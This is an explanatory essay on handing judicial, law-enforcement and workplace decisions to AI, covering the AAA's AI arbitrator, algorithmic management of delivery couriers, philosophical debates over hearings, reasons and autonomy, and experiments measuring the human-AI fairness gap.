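# Delegating Judgement to AI in Courts, Law Enforcement and Workplace Management: Why People Hesitate and How to Assess the Loss of Autonomy

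## Which judgements are being handed to machines, and in what form

Courts, public agencies and employers make decisions about people, such as whether a defendant goes home before trial, whether a driver pays a fine, and who works on Saturday. Many of these decisions now involve software. Some of it is simple and fairly old, such as a formula that turns a defendant's record into a score. Some uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can process a file of documents and produce a reasoned decision about them. *Delegation* means giving a machine all or part of a decision that a person used to make. The machine can advise a person who decides, draft a decision for a person to approve, or decide alone.

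### Advice, drafts and decisions

For years, many American judges have consulted risk assessments when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. These scores estimate how likely the person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The judge weighs the score with other factors and may ignore it. Language models now give judges a wider range of advice. Lauren Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), a feature for The Verge, describes how federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom proposed that judges treat such answers as one data point alongside dictionaries, and that they disclose what they asked. Feiner also reports a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, which found courts using AI for routine tasks like sorting filings, but also for translation, legal analysis and predicting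 case outcomes.

Traffic enforcement is a familiar example of drafting. In many American cities, a camera photographs a car running a red light, software prepares the citation, and a police officer or technician checks the image before the citation goes out. This is a form of *human review*, in which a person checks a machine's output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it.

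A machine decides alone when scheduling software assigns a worker's shifts and no manager looks at the rota first. The worker can complain and a manager can change the rota, but only after the decision has taken effect.

How a real case is classified depends on what the people involved do, whatever the procedure manual says. An officer who approves every citation without opening the photograph has left the decision to the camera. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking *automation bias*. Because of it, a system can go from drafting decisions to making them without any change to its code.

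### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two sides let a neutral third party settle their dispute privately instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that has run arbitrations since 1926, now offers an "AI arbitrator" that drafts the decision. It opened the tool in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes without a hearing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025), and has since added commercial disputes of the same kind.

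Both parties have to opt in, either in advance or after a dispute arises. If one refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. Each side then submits a position statement, its evidence and the law it relies on. The software summarises these, and each side confirms or corrects the summary. Next, the software produces a timeline, a list of claims and counterclaims, and a list of key issues, such as whether there was a valid contract and whether the contractor fulfilled it. Both parties comment on these too.

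The human arbitrator becomes involved only at this stage, receiving the summaries with the parties' comments and confirming or editing each key issue on screen. The software generates an analysis of every issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on it. The software then drafts an award (the final ruling) with reasons, drawing on handbooks in which human arbitrators describe how they evaluate the parts of a case. The arbitrator revises the draft where needed, signs it and issues it. Nothing binds the parties until then.

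According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties see only what the human arbitrator signs, never the software's analysis of the issues or its draft award. A party can therefore correct the software's summary of what happened, but cannot respond to its analysis of who should win or tell afterwards how far the arbitrator departed from the draft. Parties to ordinary arbitration don't generally see drafts either, but those drafts reflect the arbitrator's own thinking.

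The worry is sharper because the savings come from having the arbitrator start with a summary. In an ordinary case, Feiner notes, the arbitrator might start by reading hundreds of pages. If the summary leaves out something and neither party notices, an arbitrator who relies on it may well miss it too. In *AI Arbitration* (2026), a post on a Georgetown law blog, Fulya Gorer fears that arbitrators could end up checking the software's reasoning instead of doing their own.

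The Association built the tool with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, using OpenAI's models. It trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, lawyers writing in Law360 (2025), put the number of awards nearer 1,400. The training material comes from one industry and one institution. If past arbitrators favoured certain clauses or trade practices, the tool's drafts may too, as Gorer points out.

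The American Arbitration Association claims savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, and describes very similar figures for construction cases as early results. But in December 2025, a month after launch, the Law360 article had already reported that the Association expected time savings of 20–25% and cost savings from about 35%. The Association also projected that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of the current 60 to 75. Comparing the low ends of those ranges, then the high ends, gives a cut of 40–50%, about double the time saving claimed on its own page. Later cases may have matched the more modest forecast almost exactly, but until the Association says how many cases the percentages are based on, it is safer to read them as forecasts.

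The tool must have handled few cases in its early months. It had one case on its docket in February 2026, according to The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, an interview with Bridget McCormack, then president of the American Arbitration Association. The latest firm count is from March, when the tool had not yet produced an award, partly because both sides must agree to use it, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). In December 2026 the Association's page on the tool listed industry prizes and seventeen human arbitrators, but not the number of cases decided. For comparison, businesses filed almost 12,000 cases with the Association in 2025, according to its *2025 AAA Annual Report*.

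This delegation is small and limited to firms that chose it, but the Association expects to move eventually into consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Opting in means less in those disputes, because people often accept arbitration by signing a phone or job contract they have barely read, and in principle they could accept an AI arbitrator the same way.

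Arbitrators can also delegate judgement without an official tool. Bloomberg Government reports that a claimant in *LaPaglia v. Valve* accused one of the Association's arbitrators of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the accusation. A Canadian court set aside another award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how much reliance is too much, and how anyone could detect it when the award contains no glaring error. Human arbitrators signed both awards, so a signature alone is weak evidence that a human made the decision.

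### Algorithmic management

At work, employers mostly delegate judgement in smaller pieces. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, defines *algorithmic management* as the use of computer-programmed procedures, with or without AI, to coordinate labour in an organisation, so a plain rule in a scheduling program counts. The Centre's examples are assigning shifts, giving instructions, assessing performance, and handing out rewards or penalties. These fit an older scheme from the sociology of work, in which an employer controls labour through direction (telling people what to do), evaluation (checking how they did it) and discipline (rewarding or punishing them for it).

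A hypothetical but ordinary evening shows how a meal-delivery app directs a courier's work. At five o'clock, the app opens the night's slots, and she books from six to ten. At ten past six, it offers her an order, showing the pickup, drop-off and price, with half a minute to accept. She accepts, and it gives her a route.

The system also evaluates her as she works. Her phone logs where she is, how long each leg takes and what share of offers she turns down, and customers add star ratings. When the kitchen at one restaurant runs fifteen minutes behind, the system marks her delivery late because it has no field for the reason.

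By Monday her score has fallen below a threshold. The app now lets her book next week's slots only after higher-rated couriers have chosen theirs, and the Friday evenings are gone. If her score keeps falling, the platform may suspend her account. Suspending or closing a worker's account, which stops them from earning on the platform, is called *deactivation*. Losing first pick of the slots is a milder form of discipline, though over a month it could cost her a good deal of money.

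The worker may never have dealt with a manager, but the platform could still involve people in some decisions. For instance, software might assign every order alone while a member of staff approves each deactivation. Asking whether "the app" decides therefore makes little sense, because the answer can differ for each function. The stakes differ too, since a bad route delays her by ten minutes while a wrongful deactivation takes away her job.

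Conventional employers also use these methods. In the Joint Research Centre's survey of German and Spanish workers, the most common was automated allocation of work or shifts.

### What people can lose

People who say that such systems take away their autonomy can mean different things. *Work autonomy* is a worker's control over when, how and in what order to work, and over decisions made during it. *Standing* is a person's ability to be heard, to receive reasons and to contest a decision about them. *Domination* is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, without an effective check, even if that power is never used.

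Philosophers give separate arguments for caring about each, and in practice a person can lose one without losing the others. Suppose the courier's app dictates every turn, but she can ring someone who will listen to her account of the slow kitchen, explain the late mark and remove it. She has little work autonomy and a fair amount of standing. Now suppose a different app lets her choose her hours and orders, but its owner can close her account for any reason or none. She has plenty of work autonomy but is still dominated, even if the owner leaves her alone for years, and she may well take care not to displease the owner.

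The firms that use the AI arbitrator are in a much better position than she is, because either side can refuse the tool, which limits its power. Their standing might even improve. McCormack told Feiner that parties feel heard, and like it, when the tool asks them to confirm that it has their case right. That is plausible, and many human judges don't ask. But McCormack said this before the tool had produced an award, so no losing party could yet say whether it had felt heard.

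### Whether people accept it, whether it decides well, whether it is legitimate

McCormack's remark concerns *procedural justice*, the fairness of how a decision is reached rather than of its outcome. In The Verge interview she summarised the research, saying that people who feel heard, and who understand what happened and why, will accept bad news and still trust the institution more afterwards. This helps explain why people accept some decisions that go against them, but it doesn't show whether those decisions were right.

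Debates about delegation often confuse these matters. Acceptance of a machine's role is an attitude, and it can change. Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI report significantly more trust in it than those who don't, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). The title suggests that experience produces the trust, but it could equally be that people who already trusted AI were the ones who started using it. The Association also has a product to promote.

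Judging whether a machine decides well means comparing its results with those of the people it would replace, who also make mistakes. McCormack puts the error rate in criminal convictions at 3 to 5 per cent. The Association says that an arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with another arbitrator as with its software. If true, that's encouraging, but it doesn't show that the software decides correctly, because two arbitrators who agree can both be wrong.

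Legitimacy depends on who has the right to decide, and by what procedure. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that American courts might not enforce a "pure AI" award that no human had signed off on, even if both parties had agreed to it. McCormack, despite her enthusiasm, would keep criminal cases and citizens' cases against the government in public courtrooms. A more accurate model might not change either position.

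The courier's deactivation shows how much the answers can differ. She might not mind much and sign up with another app, and the software may have been right that she was slow. She could still fairly object that the platform took away her income without giving her a reason or anyone to argue with. A survey would record that she didn't mind much, and an audit of the delivery logs could confirm that she was slow, but neither would address her objection.

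## Arguments about machine judgement, autonomy and responsibility

Legal philosophers have long applied objections like the courier's to courts, which they think owe people reasons and a hearing. Other legal scholars reply that human decision-makers often fail people in the same way, and that a good machine might fail them less.

### The right to be heard

Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, argued that adjudication differs from other impartial rulings because it guarantees the affected party the right to present proofs and reasoned arguments. A judge at a livestock fair must also be impartial, but nobody has a right to present evidence to him. Fuller added that the guarantee is meaningless if the decision-maker doesn't try to decide rationally. A judge who sleeps through counsel's argument fails at the job in a way that a voter who sleeps through a political broadcast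 does not. So a process that accepts no arguments, or whose result doesn't depend on them, isn't adjudication, however accurate it may be.

This is a good argument against letting a risk assessment settle bail alone. If the score depends only on age and past arrests, nothing the defendant argues can change it. Language models are a harder case, because they take in whatever the parties submit, and Fuller's definition doesn't mention a human being. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) concludes from Fuller's view that automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms only to the extent that machines can't respond to reason. One could test a model by strengthening one side's argument to see whether the result changes, then rewording it without changing the substance to see whether the result stays the same. A model that passed would meet much of Fuller's condition,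 which some human judges might not meet when they are tired.

Fuller also thought that some decisions don't suit adjudication. His example is a collection of paintings left to two museums in equal shares. Who gets the Renoir affects who should get the Cézanne, and so on through the collection, so there is no single issue for the two sides to argue. He called such tasks "polycentric" and left them to managers or to contracts. Setting the pace in a warehouse looks like one of them, since slowing one worker changes the load on everyone further down the line. On Fuller's view, a worker would therefore have no claim to a hearing on each hour's target. But a hearing could deal with her dismissal for missing the target, because that involves an accusation, evidence and a rule.

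In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, Jeremy Waldron goes further than Fuller by explaining why people are owed a hearing. People have their own view of what they did and how a rule applies to it. A government that applies the rule without considering that view treats them, he writes, like "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house". Before imposing a penalty, a stigma or a serious loss, a government that respects people therefore has to hear them and give reasons that respond to what they said. Waldron lists ten such requirements, including an impartial tribunal, legal representation and some right of appeal.

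Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that human officials show people this respect. In welfare offices and criminal courts that process people in bulk, a powerful stranger may quickly go over a person's failings at a public hearing, and a machine might be less humiliating. Huq adds that an ordinary defendant may find criminal procedure about as baffling as an algorithm.

He's right that contact with a human is not the same as respect. But a two-minute hearing fails Waldron's test as well, so this is mostly an objection to bad hearings. The real disagreement is over whether a machine could give a good one. Waldron's list calls for a legally trained judicial officer, which presumably means a person, but his premise that people have a view of their own doesn't show that the officer must be one. Waldron would also need an argument that only someone who can understand a point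 of view can pay proper attention to it, even though many people find that obvious.

Waldron admits that letting people argue at hearings about what the law means makes it harder to predict, and that people need some predictability to plan their lives. A machine that applied fixed rules the same way every time might meet that need better than a court does. His argument is also about governments, so applying it to the courier's platform requires a further argument, probably one based on how much power the platform has over her.

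### Can a model's text count as reasons?

Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, argues in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) that the duty to give reasons is the main obstacle to AI judges. He says a court's authority over the parties depends on a justification that fits the particular case, that a higher court can review, and that a human judge wrote and can defend. Because statistical systems produce correlations rather than reasons specific to the case, he argues, they may support a judge's decision but can't replace it.

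Huq rejects the idea that the state always owes reasons. The US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explanation, and trial judges overrule objections with a single word. He also thinks machine decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the data and the aim. The first point refutes a universal duty to give reasons, but it does little to settle whether the state owes them to someone who has just lost her income. The second seems weak, because a claimant can know why an agency built a fraud detector without knowing why it flagged her.

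*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) argues against requiring human authorship. Judges often can't say with confidence why they believed one witness over another. They react, then write an explanation that they hope will persuade. Volokh would also let an AI judge give reasons that support its decision without describing how the program reached it.

That is enough for an appeal court that wants to know whether the law and the evidence support a ruling, since it can check the text whoever wrote it. But a claimant who wants to correct a mistake needs more. Suppose a system refuses her unemployment claim because it misread a date, then generates a paragraph saying that she left her job voluntarily. That reason had no bearing on the decision. She spends weeks proving that her employer laid her off, but the system still has the wrong date, so it refuses her again with a new paragraph.

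Human officials give false reasons too. Volokh points out that testers can run the same case through a program twice with one fact changed, which nobody can reliably do with a human judge. They would learn more about the real cause of a decision from this test than from a generated explanation. But a claimant usually can't run the test herself, so the agency would have to do it for her.

Giving reasons also commits a person to defending them. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for a generative AI tool to analyse hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment cases and recommend rulings, to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the ruling if they agree with it. Otherwise they revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy, so disagreeing creates extra work. A referee who signs within five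 minutes can hardly have checked the tool's reasons against a long transcript. A fair test of whether the reasons are the referee's own is whether the referee could defend them on appeal without the tool. Richard Re, in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024), expects AI to make judicial opinions easier to produce and often less deliberative, which would make that test harder to pass.

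### Mercy and the individual case

Lord Sumption, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, thinks judging requires empathy with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies" (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). He argues that AI shouldn't judge because it has no empathy. Solove and Matsumi (2023) similarly argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They think those who would automate these decisions because humans are flawed fail to take these considerations into account.

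Volokh replies that people want compassionate judgments, which need not come from compassionate judges. He proposes that a panel read decisions without knowing who wrote them and pick the most compassionate. If the panel picks the program's decisions, he sees little left to object to. Someone might still value mercy because another person chose to show it, and no panel can test for that. But a defendant facing two years in prison probably cares more about the length of the sentence than about who set it.

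Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. That's true, but it doesn't address the more modest claim that a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still object if nobody with the power to grant one will ever read the petition.

A related complaint is that machines judge people by the groups they resemble. Huq answers that humans generalise too, and that a machine can take in individual evidence. He accepts one limit, which he explains with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue. A friend who looks at it has a different sort of evidence, because she would have seen red if the screen had been red. Statistics like the owner's may be good enough for predictions, such as whether a defendant will turn up in court. They are much worse for deciding whether he committed a particular theft,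 because the figures for people like him would be the same whether he did it or not. Huq adds that punishing people on such evidence wouldn't deter them, since behaving well wouldn't change the odds against them.

Bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, give some idea of how often the details of an individual case matter. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted simple decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions about the defendant's record) to the rulings of 21 magistrates. Small trees reproduced most of the rulings, but for each magistrate, between 2% and 33% of cases didn't fit any of the good trees. The researchers checked a sample of these cases by hand, and every one involved a data error, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. Some of those cases called for individual judgement,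 while others only needed someone to notice that the record was wrong.

### Judging the judge by its output

Volokh argues for AI judges on the premises that we should assess a decision-maker by what it produces, not by how it works inside, and that we should compare a machine with an average human in the same job, since that's who it would replace. He proposes a blind contest, for example between a program and ten ordinary judges, in which a panel of experts decides whose opinions are persuasive. If the program does at least as well as the average judge, he would promote it, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking every brief. Volokh would try this first in arbitration, where the parties can consent. The American Arbitration Association's tool doesn't go as far as his proposal, because a human still signs each award.

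One problem with the contest is that a persuasive opinion can still be wrong. A program that writes very well could win over the panel while leaving out an awkward fact. Volokh partly allows for this by proposing a different test for fact-finding. Another problem is that average performance doesn't show how mistakes are distributed. A hundred average judges make different mistakes, and a higher court can spot a ruling that differs from the rest, but one program used in a hundred courtrooms makes the same mistake in all of them. Both problems call for harder tests, but neither shows that it is wrong to judge a program by its output.

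Authority is a more basic problem. Volokh's argument shows that a machine could be competent to judge, but competence doesn't confer the right to judge. A stranger who walked into a courtroom and wrote a superb opinion would have no power to bind anyone. Volokh seems to accept this, since he thinks AI judges would generally need a constitutional amendment and that public opposition may be reason enough to do without them.

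In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Jack Kieffaber (2026) directs a similar argument at textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute and not its supposed purpose. He argues that a textualist has to welcome a model that reads statutes better than the median federal judge. He imagines a new democracy that adopts an AI judge from the start, which gives the AI judge an authority it couldn't get from good output alone. But a textualist in the United States could agree that the model reads statutes better and still say that the Constitution gives the job to human judges.

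### Inconsistent judges, slow offices and a right to a human

Human judges also disagree with one another, sometimes sharply. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases and found that the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. If similar cases deserve similar treatment, a defendant's freedom shouldn't depend on which magistrate hears the case, and a single formula would remove that source of variation.

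Missing information probably doesn't explain the gap. Details absent from the database would also lower a magistrate's agreement with herself, unless the magistrates saw quite different defendants. So the complaint that human judges are inconsistent is sound, but it doesn't follow that they should be replaced. Consistency alone doesn't make decisions fair, since a county could achieve it by copying its harshest magistrate. Manchanda and colleagues themselves oppose replacing judges, partly because people need recourse when the data is wrong. A milder remedy would be to show magistrates how they differ from their colleagues.

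Delay also hurts people, and a claimant with no income may prefer a decent decision today to an excellent one later. An agency could let software approve claims at once and send possible refusals to a person. Huq rejects a similar scheme, in which people who lose can appeal to a human. He argues that better-off and more confident people would appeal more often, and that some people with bad claims would win. Automatically sending every refusal to a person would deal with the first problem but not the second, and it would cost more. It would also help only if reviewers correct more errors than they add, which field studies could test.

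These worries about review are part of Huq's broader case against a right to a human decision. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions. Huq considers whether accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning or effects on society could justify a right to a human decision, and finds that none does in general. He thinks machines are often more accurate, at least at predictions with plenty of past data. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" from a system built on sound data and checked as a whole. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums this up as a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines. But Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which make up much of what courts do.

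The hard case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into it and found the mistake. Huq says the question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it got her case wrong. He points out that criminal courts knowingly tolerate some wrongful convictions. But those courts also let convicted people appeal, and we can accept that a system will make mistakes and still correct the ones that come to light. Huq would rather fix the data, and he may be right in the long run, but Taylor needed housing in the meantime.

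This reply supports a right to have errors corrected, which is narrower than a right to have a human decide. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar position from a European perspective. He thinks the existing right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and that the law should protect human agency in other ways.

### What autonomy adds

Huq warns that words like "autonomy" and "dignity" mean little without a theory behind them. Two cases show how the main theories differ. In the first, software accurately sets a warehouse worker's pace and never requires more than she can safely do. In the second, an agency correctly refuses a benefit claim but gives no reasons.

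The most familiar theory treats autonomy as self-government, in which people act on aims and judgements they would accept as their own on reflection. The warehouse worker may have chosen the job freely, but during the shift she makes almost none of the judgements about how to do it. An accurate system still makes those judgements for her, and she never complained that the pace was wrong. People can dispute how much this matters, since an assembly line or a strict foreman would take away the same judgements, and she may be glad not to have to make them. The claimant's loss is different because she doesn't know why the agency refused her, so she can't tell whether to reapply, look for more evidence or give up.

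Political philosophers in the republican tradition care about domination. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. By this argument, it hardly matters whether today's pace is accurate. The employer dominates the worker if it can raise the pace tomorrow and her only choice is to keep up or leave. It doesn't dominate her if a union agreement caps the pace and she can challenge her target, even if she works at the same speed. In both cases the employer holds the power, not the software, which has no will of its own.

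The claimant's position depends on whether she can check the agency's power. She has a check on paper if a statute limits what the agency may do and a tribunal hears appeals, but the right to appeal is weak if she doesn't know the grounds for the decision. Critics of republicanism object that nearly everyone could interfere with someone, which would make domination too common to be a useful concept. Requiring an effective check answers much of this objection, though people will disagree about how effective it has to be. Huq shares the worry about concentrated power but doubts that individual rights do much against it, because scattered individuals rarely use them together. A union agreement avoids that problem because the workers are already organised.

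In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham argue that respecting someone's autonomy means treating her according to principles she could reasonably endorse as a person with her own aims. They assess automated systems by how reliable the system is, whether it holds people responsible for things they control, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some people more than others. They also argue that people are owed information about important decisions, because they need it to act and to make sense of their own lives.

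The accurate pacing system does rather well on this account. It's reliable, and if it stops the clock when a conveyor jams, it doesn't penalise the worker for things she can't control. She could reasonably accept it, provided the penalties for falling behind aren't too harsh. The claimant has the stronger complaint, since even a correct decision leaves her without information she is owed. The account's weak point is that an employer and a worker may disagree about which pace or penalty she could reasonably accept, and it doesn't specify who decides.

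The theories therefore differ more on the worker's case than on the claimant's. Under all of them, there is something wrong with an unexplained refusal, even when it is correct. Accuracy carries much weight only under the last theory, so an employer who wants to defend the pacing system has to show more than that it's accurate.

### Who answers for a mistake

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, a problem Andreas Matthias (2004) named the *responsibility gap*. They argue that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and that nobody, including the people who built it, fully controls or foresees what a learning system will do. They also argue that the system itself cannot bear responsibility.

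The obvious reply is that the institution using the system remains answerable. An agency that automates benefit decisions can't predict which cases the system will get wrong, but it knows there will be some and chose to use the system anyway. Employers already answer for staff whose actions they can't fully predict. Answering for a mistake here means explaining it, correcting it and paying for the damage, and an institution can do all of this without having foreseen that particular error. Rubel, Castro and Pham use the term "agency laundering" for an organisation's attempt to escape responsibility by using a system to make a decision and then talking as if the system were to blame.

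The reply doesn't close the gap completely, because people who suffer a serious wrong often want a particular person to blame, and sometimes nobody was careless enough to deserve blame. That may be uncomfortable, but it's better than blaming someone who doesn't deserve it.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016) uses high-profile accidents involving automated systems, and the media coverage of them, to show how the wrong person can be blamed. In the version given by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, she draws a comparison with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish traces the problem to mismatches between control and responsibility, according to the University of Miami's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple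 Zones'*.

A benefits referee with five minutes per case could easily end up in this position. If a wrongful refusal makes the news, the referee's signature is on it. The agency can say that a human made the final decision, and formally that's true. The referee bears some responsibility, and more if they had time to read the file and didn't. But if the agency set the five-minute target, it should answer for the errors that nobody could catch in that time.

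## Experiments on machine judges and automated law enforcement

Psychologists and legal scholars mostly use *vignette experiments* to study how people react when a machine judges them. They write versions of a short case that differ only in who decides, for instance a judge or an algorithm, and randomly assign each participant one version to read. Participants then rate the procedure, often from 1 to 7. Because assignment is random, the groups should have similar politics and experience of courts. If people who read about the algorithm give clearly lower ratings, the algorithm is very probably the reason.

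### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts, yet many people still rely on experts. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their cash bonus. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Researchers now use *algorithm aversion* to mean preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs at least as well.

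Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective, and more when the researchers stressed the quantitative side of a task.

People can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but court decisions are harder to check. If a released defendant fails to turn up, the judge misjudged the risk, but nobody can look up the correct sentence for manslaughter. A person who wants a human to set the sentence therefore isn't obviously making a mistake, and experiments on courts mostly measure how fair people think a procedure is. The *human-AI fairness gap* is how much less fair people rate a procedure when a machine decides than when a human does.

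### The robot court studies

Chen and colleagues measured this gap in two experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. They ran the first in September 2020 with 1,710 Americans, recruited using quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Everyone read about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses his case. In one story, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, and the dispute goes to arbitration. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he robs a bank, the teller dies of a heart attack, and he gets fifteen years, the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

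The researchers varied three things in each story. The decision-maker was either an experienced human or an algorithm, both described as very good at the job. John either had a hearing or didn't, and if the algorithm held the hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. The decision either followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace or came from a process too complex to describe in simple terms.

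On average, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.466 points lower than the human's on a seven-point scale. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points, and a decision that people could retrace raised them by 0.305. The published standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points, so the gap between the algorithm and the human was modest, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Many people who read about the algorithm must therefore have given higher ratings than many who read about the human.

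The type of case mattered more than who decided it. Participants gave the human arbitrator in the camera dispute an average of 3.59, but gave the algorithm that sentenced John to fifteen years in prison about 4.42. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, though they didn't design the study to test this. Participants may also have thought that John was right about the camera. If distrust of arbitration is the reason, it complicates the argument for trying AI judges there first, since people would be suspicious of arbitration even without AI.

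The second experiment, in March 2021, had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story. The gap was 0.578 points, about a third of a standard deviation. A hearing added 0.287 points and a retraceable decision added 0.295, almost the same as before.

Chen and colleagues wondered whether a hearing before a machine would seem pointless. They found no significant difference between how much a hearing raised the algorithm's rating and how much it raised the judge's. The judge's rating rose by 0.47 points in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second, and the algorithm's by 0.13 and 0.23. The gap in either experiment could be due to chance, but the judge gained more in both, so it's too early to say that people value the two kinds of hearing equally.

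Participants rated an algorithm that offered both a hearing and a retraceable decision about as fair as a judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this *algorithmic offsetting*. But a court could also have the judge hold a hearing and explain the decision, and the judge would then be rated fairer again. Offsetting makes most sense where people now get no hearing and a machine could cheaply give them one, as might happen with small refunds. It makes less sense for bail, where a defendant normally appears before a judge already.

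### Reasons written for one person

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), Henning and Langenbach tested written reasons in a similar way. They asked 4,250 people in Germany about a refugee who wants to move nearer his sister, a mother who wants a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's programme. Some participants saw only the decision. Others also saw either an empty statement that it followed the "applicable regulations", the general rule, or the rule with an explanation of how it applied to the person. Some of these explanations gave the reasons for the result, and others described what would have had to be different for it to change.

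The individual explanations raised fairness ratings more than the general rule did. They also raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones, and in some cases nearly eliminated the difference between the two. So people don't seem to reward just any text that looks like a reason. But Henning and Langenbach wrote the explanations themselves, and participants couldn't check whether an explanation described how the system had really reached its decision. A fluent false explanation would presumably have earned the same ratings, but it wouldn't help a claimant whose file contains the wrong date.

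### Why people rate the machine lower

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how often the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he'd had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. They then used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through a particular belief. If people thought the algorithm was less fair only because they expected it to make more mistakes, people who expected the same number of mistakes would give the same fairness rating whether or not the algorithm made the decision.

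In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding John's perspective for 12.0%, and his having a voice for only 2.0%. The public seems to worry more about whether the machine gets the case right than about whether it has empathy, though Lord Sumption may still be right that judging requires empathy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap could shrink, or even reverse, as people come to see machines as accurate.

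That conclusion needs some caution because the researchers could randomise who decided John's case but not what participants believed about accuracy. They acknowledge that the analysis rests on a strong assumption they can't verify. Participants also rated fairness before they answered the other questions, so someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge could have given it a lower accuracy rating afterwards to be consistent.

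Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, got a different result with other public decisions. Their 1,598 American participants rated a machine deciding alone as about as accurate as a human deciding alone (4.83 against 4.90 out of 7) but less fair, so perceived accuracy can't explain the difference in fairness. More accurate machines might therefore win over some people, while others would still object to a machine they believed was right.

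### Adding a human reviewer

Few courts plan to let an algorithm decide alone, so it is more practical to test how people view decisions by a human who sees the algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. The two research teams tested this together in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). Across two experiments, 7,651 people rated the fairness of a decision in a bail, sentencing or arbitration case. Some read that a human had decided alone, some that an algorithm had, and some that a human had decided after seeing the algorithm's recommendation.

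Overall, human review closed the human-AI fairness gap, even when the review was brief. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an earlier summary of the work, covers more than 4,800 observations and explains that the researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

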